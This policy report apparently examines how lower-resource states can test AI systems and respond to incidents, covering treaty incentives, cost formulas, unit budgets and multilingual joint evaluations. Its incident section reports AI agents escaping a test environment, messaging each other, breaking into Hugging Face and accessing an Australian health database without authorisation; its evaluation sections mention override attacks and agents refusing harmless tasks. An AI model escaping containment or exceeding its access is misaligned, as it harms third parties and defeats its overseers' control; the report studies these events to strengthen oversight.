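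Governments have the most control over the systems they buy. A purchase contract can require the supplier to allow testing and fix faults before the final payment, without any new law on private companies. A commitment to test these systems needs a threshold that excludes low-risk software such as spell-checkers. It could start with systems that affect medical care, welfare payments, policing or the right to enter the country. The Council of Europe's convention also applies most fully to systems that governments buy, because its flexibility for private companies does not extend to public authorities.

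Adopting a common licensing standard would be much more demanding. Trager and colleagues suggest three licences: one for building and releasing models above a compute threshold, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips. Data centres would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers training the most advanced models.

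In many lower-resource states, such a law would have almost nothing to license. It could still stop a developer from moving there to escape rules elsewhere. But that mainly protects other countries, which is a good reason for them to pay the whole cost. For the poorest states, it seems better to start with the first three commitments and add licensing if large data centres are built there.

### Certifying states instead of companies

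Trager and colleagues propose enforcing such standards through trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. It would certify states, which would supervise their own companies. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories, where they might learn technical secrets.

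Participating states would then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those states. Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines but cannot punish anyone. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.

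Governments often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that traded freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. But if one very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could quickly collapse.

If a state can't build its own regulator, the organisation could monitor companies on request and leave legal penalties to the government. The state would avoid the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data. This part of the proposal is closest to a capacity fund, and a group of willing governments could offer the service without the trade bans.

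The bans would hurt some countries more than others. A country that sells AI products has a lot to lose from exclusion, whereas one that only uses AI would mainly lose access to chips and tools, including some it needs for testing. If certification came before the money to meet the standard, the poorest states would probably fail first. The ozone treaty avoided much of this problem by giving developing countries later deadlines and a fund.

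### Benefits in return for safety

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how richer states and AI companies could share resources such as computing power and data, access to finished models, or part of the financial proceeds. They could make some of this conditional on taking part in safety agreements. The logic is that all states may be better off with common standards, but each has a reason to ignore them if it fears they will hold back its own industry. Benefits that only participants receive give each state a reason to take part.

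Many treaties are deals of this kind. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be read as payment for access to genetic resources. Most lower-resource states have far less leverage over AI than India and China had over the ozone treaty. They can offer votes, markets, data and a promise not to shelter unsafe developers, but these may not be enough to get good terms.

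The benefit must also be something the state would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use models near the frontier, often by downloading them for free. Access to an ordinary model would therefore be a weak inducement. Trained staff and a working test laboratory would be a stronger one, because the market is less likely to supply them.

Critics fear that such conditions would reproduce the dependence that benefit sharing is supposed to reduce. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. It could also let a country build its public services around a shared model, then threaten to withdraw the model. A supplier could require a country to use only the supplier's cloud services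 or to refrain from developing a competing model.

The worry has precedents. India feared technological dependence during the ozone talks, according to the Stimson Center. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions for common security, and the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) stresses that AI development and governance already take place within imbalances of power. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives, while the G7 countries had joined all of them.

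This objection seems decisive against conditions that have nothing to do with safety, such as exclusive cloud contracts or diplomatic support. It is weaker against requiring the country to report incidents, because the grant pays for the reporting system itself. Still, whoever writes the reporting rules decides what counts as harm, and recipients need a real say in that. Donors could also agree never to disable tools they have already delivered, so that a dispute would affect only future payments. An AI agreement could adopt the ozone treaty's protection for countries whose promised support falls short, and go further by suspending a duty when the money for it does not arrive.

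### An incremental cost for AI capacity

An AI version of the Multilateral Fund's incremental cost could use one more term, because testing teams can share software and methods in a way that factories cannot share machines:

*I* = *R* − *B* − *S*

Here *I* is the incremental cost, *R* is the cost of the capacity the commitment requires, *B* is what the state would spend on that capacity anyway, and *S* is the net saving from shared tools. Suppose, for illustration, that the required team and equipment cost $600,000 a year, the government had already planned to spend $150,000, and shared tools save $100,000. The incremental cost is then $350,000.

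*R* depends on how negotiators word the commitment. A commitment to run a contact point requires an official and a phone line, but a promise to test "high-risk systems" could mean five tests a year or five hundred. *R* also changes with the technology, since a team that can test a chatbot may not be able to test an agent that makes payments. A fund could reduce this uncertainty by defining a standard team for each commitment and reviewing its cost every two or three years.

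*B* is the hardest term to measure. Governments rarely have a budget line for AI testing and may record what they do spend under software contracts. A ministry also has an incentive to understate its plans. If it convinced the fund that it would have spent only $50,000, the incremental cost in the example would rise by $100,000. The fund could fix *B* at average spending in the years before anyone proposed the grant. This would discourage governments from cutting their budgets to qualify, although the generous HFC baselines show that negotiators can inflate even a historical average.

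When a government buys an AI system for its own use, it would be more sensible for the fund to pay most of the cost of testing at first and reduce its share as the government's budget for AI purchases grows. One could reasonably argue that the fund should pay nothing, because a careful government would test a welfare system before paying for it, and the full cost therefore belongs in *B*. But that would exclude the states least able to test.

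The savings term, *S*, looks easier than it is. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) argues that sharing evaluation methods, and possibly software, would spare other institutes from duplicating work. But a test written in English for American hospitals needs new questions and local data before it is useful in a Malawian clinic, and somebody has to pay to build and maintain it. The net saving per state is therefore

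*S* = *g* − *a* − *F*/*n*

where *g* is what the tool saves, *a* is the cost of adapting it, *F* is the yearly cost of the tool itself, and *n* is the number of states that use it. If *g* is $160,000, *a* is $30,000 and *F* is $1.2 million, forty states each save $100,000. With only eight users, each state's share of the tool rises to $150,000, and the tool costs $20,000 more per state than it saves. The fund must also avoid subtracting the same money twice. If $40,000 of the government's planned spending was for software that the shared tool replaces, that sum should come out of *B*.

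Most of this arithmetic may be unnecessary for the poorest states. Their planned spending is probably close to zero, and they all need roughly the same small team, so the formula gives nearly the same answer for each. A flat grant would be quicker and cheaper to administer. The full calculation makes more sense for middle-income countries with existing institutes or large technology budgets.

### What to count instead of kilograms

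Counts of tests and trainees are easy to inflate. A team can split one test into ten or run the same simple script every week. A training programme can raise its attendance by holding larger sessions, as the climate technology centre did. Better measures would show whether an office can do its job and whether anyone acts on its work.

| Commitment | Misleading count | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
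| Contact point | Offices named | Share of unannounced trial alerts answered in time |
| Incident reporting | Reports filed | Share of independently discovered incidents already on record |
| Testing government purchases | Tests run and people trained | Share of planted faults found, and purchases changed as a result |
| Licensing standard | Laws passed | Outside audit of how officials apply the law |

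Testing national teams with planted faults would work much like the checks on medical laboratories, where an outside body sends samples whose contents it already knows. A trusted institute could prepare a copy of a benefits chatbot with twenty known faults, some of which appear only in a local language. The national team would test it for two weeks, and an independent examiner would score the faults it found, giving more weight to dangerous ones and deducting points for false alarms. The institute would need new faults each time, because teams would otherwise learn to pass the test instead of learning to evaluate systems. It would also need local experts to design the faults, since examiners abroad could overlook the same problems that foreign testers do.

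A high score shows skill, but not whether the warnings influence the ministry's decisions. An auditor could check this by sampling purchases to see whether the ministry fixed, delayed or cancelled anything after a warning. Setting a target for cancellations would be a mistake, because there may be little to cancel if suppliers are good. It would help to agree before each test what result would change the decision. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar suggestion for dangerous-capability evaluations, which is to start from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act and work backwards to a practical test.

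To check a country's incident reporting, outside researchers could search news reports, court cases, complaints and developers' records. If they found twenty serious incidents and the national office had recorded twelve of them, the office would score 60%. This works badly in a country with a weak press and few courts, where the researchers might find almost nothing. A rise in reported incidents is also ambiguous, and in the first few years it would more likely reflect better reporting than more harm.

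Audits of a licensing law could use the method of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Its assessors review a country's laws and also judge how well the country achieves eleven defined outcomes. Outcomes are harder to fake than a list of statutes, but rating them relies on the assessors' judgment, and governments will contest a bad result.

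The fund should be cautious about tying much money to any of these scores. A team that misses half the planted faults may need more help, and it could lose the few engineers it has if the fund cuts its grant. It would be safer to guarantee core salaries and make only later expansion depend on results. Aviation again offers a precedent. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

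## Building testing capacity in a lower-resource state

Running a model is usually the cheapest part of testing it. Choosing what to test, writing realistic questions and judging the answers take far more work. In a lower-resource state, that work depends on people who know the local languages and public services. A fund for testing capacity would therefore spend most of its money on staff.

### One test from start to finish

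Suppose a health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that advises nurses in rural clinics, in English and Kiswahili. The ministry's testing team needs different things at each step.

| Step | Staff | Data | Computing power | Legal authority | What countries can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Nurses, a ministry official | Clinic complaints and error records | None | A mandate from the ministry | Lists of known risks |
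| Write or adapt the test | Nurses, native speakers, a test designer | Realistic questions with agreed answers | A laptop | Permission to use health data | Question templates, scoring rules |
| Get access to the model | A lawyer, an engineer | The model's version and settings | An internet connection | A contract clause or the supplier's consent | Template contracts |
| Run the test | An engineer | The finished questions | Paid model access | Permission to send data abroad | Software, help with faults |
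| Grade the answers | Nurses who speak each language | A sample marked by people | A second AI model | Confidentiality agreements | Scoring guides, graders for shared languages |
| Interpret and act | A statistician, a ministry official | Results by language, a human baseline | A laptop | Power to delay or refuse the purchase | Results, report templates |

The team should start with a question it can answer by counting, such as how often a chatbot recommends a dose that would harm a child, rather than a vague one such as whether the chatbot is safe. According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to work out which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something.

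The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers how to choose and run an existing test. It does not cover writing new tests or interpreting results, which are probably where a new team needs the most help. An English test needs more than translation to be suitable for a Kiswahili-speaking clinic. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that translated tests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. The English originals may also have been in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

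A team that adjusts its prompts to get the best out of a model needs separate questions for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% of the rest for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. With 500 questions, the final score might rest on only 125, and a result of 90% could then be off by about five points either way. A team testing a finished product can use most of its questions for the final score, because the supplier has already fixed the settings.

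The lawyer should ask for access to the whole application, because testing only the underlying model would miss the supplier's instructions and medical documents. The engineer needs to record which model answered each question. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes safeguards that send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models, so a team asking medical questions could test a different model without realising it. Anthropic also keeps data for 30 days by default, which is a good reason to use fictional patients in the tests.

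Free software from Britain (Inspect) and Singapore (Moonshot) can send the questions and store the answers. The network recommends starting with a small trial run, then running each question several times because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Hosting companies can also run the same model with different settings, and some versions perform worse.

A second AI model can grade thousands of answers in an hour, but people need to mark a sample in each language to see whether its grades are reliable. The team should then report each language separately. If the chatbot scores 95% in English and 75% in Kiswahili, a ministry that sees only the 85% average will miss the problem. Knowing how often nurses make the same mistakes without the chatbot also helps, since a 4% error rate could be an improvement in one clinic and a danger in another.

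### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint exercises to learn how to test models across languages. In the first, in 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions, according to Korea AISI. The network, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, acknowledged that at least two of these tests were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. The exercise was mainly meant to find out whether institutes could run the same test and compare results.

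*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. Institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's rules. A separate part of the exercise used over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

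Human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages. Both models performed worst on attempts to override their rules. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry might therefore gain more from choosing the right model than from waiting for developers to close the gap with English.

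These scores are a poor guide to current models because both tested models were old by late 2026. Most results also came from a single run with few graders. The lessons about grading are probably less dated. The AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, a model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

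Local knowledge also mattered for the questions. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a password in a file that the user wanted to publish.

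One model passed 46% of its tasks on average and the other 23%, both far below the scores for conversation. But an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool, so the failure rate doesn't measure danger alone. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one of the two models did better in English. With 156 tasks, chance can move a pass rate of 40% up or down by about eight points, so small differences between languages are weak evidence of a real gap.

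The two AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language, and were usually too lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A team that relied on an AI grader alone could approve a system that a native speaker would reject.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Recent studies have found that safeguards can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. It is unclear whether this is due to the models or the filters that developers add, so testers need to examine the two separately. The forum suggests full tests for a few priority languages, basic tests for more, and a minimum safety standard for the rest. Governments may disagree with developers about which languages to prioritize, which is another reason for governments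 to have their own testers.

### Three levels of capacity

The simplest capacity is reading and checking other people's results, which an analyst and a lawyer can do. Before a ministry relies on a supplier's safety report, they would ask which version of the model the supplier tested, whether the test included local languages, and whether people had checked the AI grader. They could also repeat a small part of the test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers cut a 14,000-question knowledge test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This level of capacity suits very small states and those whose governments use little AI.

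Testing AI applications in local languages and settings takes a team of about six, plus part-time graders. This work suits a state whose ministries regularly buy AI for health care, welfare or policing, especially if its languages are missing from tests done elsewhere. Such governments can't count on users to notice faults. In a national survey in South Africa, about two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

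Joining tests of frontier models is far more demanding, even for rich countries. Only three members of the network ran the cybersecurity tests of agents in the third joint testing exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Cost is one limit on how well a poor state can test AI models. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent working on a long task uses millions of them. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the best models could usually complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled human about 14 hours, up from about 2. A poor state that could afford only the lower limit might wrongly conclude that a model was harmless.

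At Anthropic's basic price for text sent to Claude Fable 5.2, an attempt at a task that uses fifty million tokens would cost $400, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $200,000. Discounts for text the model has already processed could cut this sharply, while having the model generate a lot of text would raise it. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the cost of thorough and timely frontier testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year, although any given capability soon becomes cheaper to test.

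Frontier testing makes sense for a few larger middle-income countries that have their own institute and specialists, such as India or Brazil. Other states can contribute to joint tests without building a laboratory. Kenya, for example, wrote ten fraud tasks and simulated tools for a joint exercise testing AI agents. A state can also do different levels of testing for different risks. It might test its own welfare chatbot but rely on Britain's results for biological weapons.

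### Programmes already under way

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, February 2026), a brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. "Assurance" here means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Practitioners lacked computing power, money and people with the right mix of skills. One of them said that the companies in developing countries that test their systems mostly have foreign clients and are responding to foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act. If that is typical, systems built for local use are tested least.

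Kenya's data protection law has made testing more expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to leave data on local devices and use complex encryption to test AI systems legally. Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could have protected privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost. A narrow legal exemption for safety tests on anonymous data might therefore help Kenyan testers as much as a grant would.

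In India, researchers found that a widely used English test for bias covered race, religion and gender but not caste. They checked and rewrote its questions, had people review them, translated them into seven Indian languages and checked the translations. They also had to design new ways of scoring before they could test any models. A government can find such problems more quickly, as Singapore did. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Singapore brought together more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries, who got models to give over 1,000 stereotyped answers in regional languages.

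Dias puts Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety at about $7 million, more than three times India's. An allocation does not guarantee a working test programme, and some of the work in Latin America is happening outside government. Somos Civic Lab is developing exercises in which officials and affected communities look for faults in AI systems and then invite the developers to fix them.

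Regional networks are also growing, though they have produced more research and teaching than tests. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town have set up the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with British and Canadian public money. The centre runs a network of policymakers from seven African and Asian countries, including Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia, and helped launch another with partners in Brazil and India.

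### A yearly budget for a small unit

A national unit that tests six applications a year, two of them agents, could cost about $460,000. The staff costs, hourly rates and working times below are assumptions for a lower-middle-income country, not survey figures. The sums for the office, laptops, training and the outside check are also assumptions.

Each application gets 1,500 questions, 500 in each of three languages, and the unit runs every question five times. Each agent also gets 150 tasks in each language, with eight attempts at every task.

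| Item | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Head of unit | Full yearly cost | $60,000 |
| Two engineers | 2 × $45,000 | $90,000 |
| Test designer with training in statistics | Full yearly cost | $40,000 |
| Lawyer for contracts and data | Full yearly cost | $35,000 |
| Language coordinator | Full yearly cost | $25,000 |
| Writing questions | 1,500 × 15 minutes × $10 an hour × 6 tests | $22,500 |
| Human grading | 1,500 × 2 graders × 5 minutes × $10 an hour × 6 tests | $15,000 |
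| Nurses and other specialists | 100 hours × $30 × 6 tests | $18,000 |
| Model access and AI grading | 45,000 answers at 10.8 cents, tripled for trials and mistakes | $15,000 |
| Agent tests | 2 agents × 3,600 attempts × $1.84 | $13,000 |
| Laptops and a rented processor | $4,000 + 12 × $500 | $10,000 |
| Office, internet and backup power | Lump sum | $30,000 |
| Training and travel | Lump sum | $25,000 |
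| Outside check of the unit's work | Lump sum | $20,000 |
| Contingency | About 10% | $42,000 |
| **Total** | | **$460,500** |

The price of 10.8 cents assumes that, for each answer, the application reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and the AI grader reads 4,000 and writes 500. It uses Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, which are $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI charges a quarter as much for GPT-6 Sol. The processor price of $500 a month is roughly what Google charges for its weakest one, according to Dias.

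The cost per agent attempt is an average from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts. This is the least reliable figure in the budget. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the cost of a full test varied by a factor of thousands, depending on the test, the model and the software around it. The government should set a spending limit before testing a complicated agent.

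Staff and part-time helpers account for two-thirds of the total, while model access and agent tests account for about 6%. The unit would need another $31,000 if model prices doubled, but another $275,000 if it had to double staff pay to compete with private employers. A fund that offered poorer states free computing power but no money for salaries would therefore help with the smaller expense.

The unit would cost more than four times the average yearly grant for a national ozone unit, but less than 5% of the average budget in the network of institutes. Its value depends on how much AI the government buys. If the government made two purchases a year instead of six, the unit would still cost about $400,000, or $200,000 per test. That government would do better to employ only the head and the lawyer, for $95,000, and have its tests done elsewhere.

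### When a regional centre is cheaper

Eight such units would cost about $3.7 million a year. If the eight governments set up a regional centre instead, each would keep its lawyer, language coordinator, local graders and specialists, and spend $20,000 on an office and travel. That would come to $135,500 per country, or about $1.1 million for all eight.

The centre employs twelve people at an average of $70,000, more than the national units pay, because it has to attract specialists from abroad. It spends $224,000 on model access and agent tests, the same as the eight units combined, plus $310,000 on premises, equipment, travel and outside checks. With a 10% contingency, the whole arrangement costs about $2.7 million, or $338,000 per country, which is 27% less than separate units cost.

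The saving depends on how similar the countries' purchases are. The eight national units would have 32 technical staff between them, whereas the centre has twelve to do the same 48 tests. Twelve can be enough if several health ministries buy the same chatbot or if neighbouring countries can use the same test design. If the tests have little in common, the centre will need more staff, and the saving disappears at about 24 staff.

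A common language helps only partly, since two Kiswahili-speaking countries can have different drug names, benefit rules and privacy laws. Some governments forbid sending certain data abroad, so the centre may have to send its software to the country instead of collecting the data. Governments may also be slow to agree on shared tests, as they were on shared projects at the climate technology centre.

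As a practical compromise, the centre could keep the software, train graders and employ the specialists no single country could keep busy. National officials would choose the risks, write the local questions and decide whether to buy. An existing institution such as the Cape Town hub could take on the regional work more quickly than a new one, although other governments would want some control over its priorities.

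### Staff who leave

Dias describes a persistent brain drain from developing countries as skilled people leave for better pay and careers. This would badly affect a small unit. If each engineer has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, a unit with two engineers has a 44% chance of losing at least one. One departure would halve its engineering capacity, whereas a regional centre with twelve staff would lose a twelfth of its team.

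More courses would help find replacements for staff who leave. The International Programme on AI Evaluation had a class of more than 30 in 2026, according to *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest (2026)*, and over 1,000 people registered for the Global Center on AI Governance's free course. But registering for an online course is a long way from being able to run a test. Better skills will also make it easier for people to leave.

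The unit can reduce the damage from staff leaving by keeping good records. The network advises evaluators to save full logs, label every version of a test and write down each change they make. These records would also let a new engineer repeat last year's work. This work is less likely to lead part-time nurses and translators to emigrate, since it isn't their main career. Some engineers will move to a local hospital or software company, where their skills still benefit the country. A fund should treat training as a recurring cost.

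### Tests that go out of date

A supplier can change the model inside an application after the government has bought it. Tests also lose value as questions leak into training data or become too easy. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test questions private and updating them regularly.

Rerunning a test is cheap, however. In the budget above, collecting all 7,500 answers again for one application would cost about $800 in model access and AI grading, plus $2,500 for people to mark one answer to each question. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of a new model and wait for the test result before switching to it.

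Local questions may also stay useful longer than frontier tests. A question about doses for children stays current until medical advice changes, even if models get better at mathematics. The unit could, for example, replace a quarter of its questions each year and keep the rest for comparison. Dangerous-capability evaluations need more frequent and expensive updates, which is another reason to leave them to countries that already do them.

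### Results that nobody acts on

Testing a system wastes money if the ministry has already paid for it and intends to use it whatever the result. The unit should therefore begin with ministries that still have a decision to make. Organisations using AI for social programmes already do something similar. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* reports that they test until they know enough to continue, adapt or pause a project.

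Dias warns that poorer countries may hesitate to regulate foreign AI companies for fear of trade threats or cuts in aid. Refusing to buy a faulty product is less confrontational, because any customer can do it.

This leaves out the AI that people choose for themselves. Dias notes that India and Brazil are the second- and third-largest users of ChatGPT. A procurement unit has no power over this personal use, though it can publish its findings and warn the public. A large developer may ignore a small country, but it would find a joint result from ten governments harder to dismiss. However, the network's second exercise did not disclose which model got which score, so neither developer faced much public pressure to fix the faults. If lower-resource states contribute their languages and experts to such tests, they could reasonably ask in return that the published results name each model.

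## Building incident-response capacity

Testing a system before buying it will not catch every fault, and a government can only test what it is about to buy. It also needs a way to deal with harm from AI already in use, including AI run by companies abroad. In the two best-known incidents of 2026, AI agents entered the systems of organisations that had not asked them to do anything. A small state can do much of the response work itself, because it largely consists of answering calls, keeping records and switching off systems the state owns. Finding out what a model did is much harder, because the developer usually holds the evidence.

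### From the first complaint to the review

Suppose a welfare ministry uses AI to check pension claims. The supplier updates the system, which then stops payments to 2,000 people who are still entitled to them.

| Stage | What a small state can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Count complaints and watch for odd totals | The developer's records of what the model did |
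| Reporting | Run one phone number and a short form | Reports from foreign developers |
| Triage | Judge who is harmed and whether it is continuing | Advice on whether the fault is in the model |
| Containment | Stop using the system and return to manual work | A developer or cloud provider able to block or restore it |
| Notification | Call neighbours that use the same system | Up-to-date contacts and governments willing to pass on warnings |
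| Review | Interview staff and publish the findings | Logs and time with the supplier's engineers |

No computer alarm would go off, because the system would be running normally. Each local office might hear from a few angry pensioners and treat their cases as separate mistakes. But if the ministry usually stops 300 pensions a month and suddenly stops 2,300, a clerk with a spreadsheet can spot the problem. The clerk then needs somewhere to report it, and a rule that protects staff who report a fault in their own department.

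In triage, officials decide what to deal with first. The World Internet Conference recommends prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For harms that would be hard to reverse, it recommends that operators plan in advance for human takeover, a return to an earlier version, or shutdown. The ministry can repay a missed pension, but someone may go without medicine in the meantime, so this case should be among the first that officials handle.

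To contain the harm, the ministry can pay everyone on last month's list while staff check claims by hand. This works only if the ministry kept the list and still employs people who can do the checks. The supplier can restore the earlier version of the system. If the system uses a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot recall the copies, and the government may have to ask a cloud provider to shut down a server. A provider with no office in the country may be slow to answer, and a better-equipped government can help by making the request.

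Public health and nuclear safety have rules for warning other countries. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require each country to keep a contact point reachable at all times, and to report certain health emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify other states that may be affected by a nuclear accident. AI has no equivalent, so if the pension supplier also serves three neighbouring countries, those countries will hear about the fault only if somebody decides to tell them.

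The World Internet Conference names post-incident review and cross-border exercises among the most evident gaps in the 24 countries it assessed. A ministry can make a review much easier by writing a purchase contract that requires the supplier to keep its logs for a year and hand them over after an incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards, as testers often do in dangerous-capability evaluations. The agents were trying to solve the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

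There had been warning signs for two months. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) pieced together the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in early August. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and on 26 May they first gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw the agents had used, but the agents later got out through a different one.

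OpenAI's investigation then led it to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because someone had used them to attack it, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Before this exchange, OpenAI knew its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had harmed, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI also identified other organisations whose exposed credentials the agents had used.

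A competent hosting company in a country with no response team could probably have contained the attack just as well, since cancelling credentials doesn't require government help. But a small university whose password the agents had found might not have noticed anything, and OpenAI would have had to find somebody there who understood the warning. A national team is useful here mainly because a foreign company can find it and because it knows whom to call locally.

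The best place to detect this incident was inside OpenAI. The company says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It plans to extend its monitoring and centralise its incident response. Better detection at a few developers would protect countries far more than a new monitoring centre in each one.

### The Australian health database

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the access to June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. One model had entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics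 Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen records tied to individual patients.

The public therefore heard about the access at least twelve weeks after it happened. EconoTimes does not report who noticed it or when OpenAI told Canberra, so officials may have known much sooner.

A health ministry without a response team would most likely have learned of such access from the developer or a journalist, and would then have had to decide whether to believe that no patient records were involved. Australia can ask its own specialists to examine the server's logs. A poorer ministry may have nobody to do this, and if it deletes logs after 30 days, nothing would be left to examine by September. Storing a year of logs for important databases is cheap, and foreign experts could read them after an incident.

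The case also shows a limit of purchase contracts, which can require a government's suppliers to report faults but don't cover an agent that comes in uninvited. Laws that require developers to report incidents are mostly written for the authorities of the place that passed them, and neither California's 2025 law on advanced AI nor the European Union's AI Act gives Kenya or Nepal a right to a warning. The California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU law, reports of serious incidents go to the member state where the incident occurred.

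The countries where the developers are based could close this gap by requiring a developer to notify the national contact point of any country whose systems its models enter without permission. This would cost a lower-resource state almost nothing beyond staffing the contact point, and it would probably help more than any detection equipment a fund could buy.

### Who heard about the cryptography weaknesses

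On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

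Some governments already knew about the discovery. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. The US had also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Governments without a briefing had to rely on public statements and the press.

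There is a good case for this secrecy, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The main remedy, adopting the newer standards, is also public, so any country can begin. But a government that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which do know, plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. A state with two cryptography specialists will need much longer, so an early warning would be worth more to it than to Britain.

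Uncertainty can itself do harm. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell sharply and that, according to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A central bank with no expert to call would have had to judge from the news whether its payment system was safe. The US or Britain could have helped by telling every national response team, in confidence, which kinds of system to check first. They might reasonably have refused, because even that advice would narrow down where the weaknesses lie.

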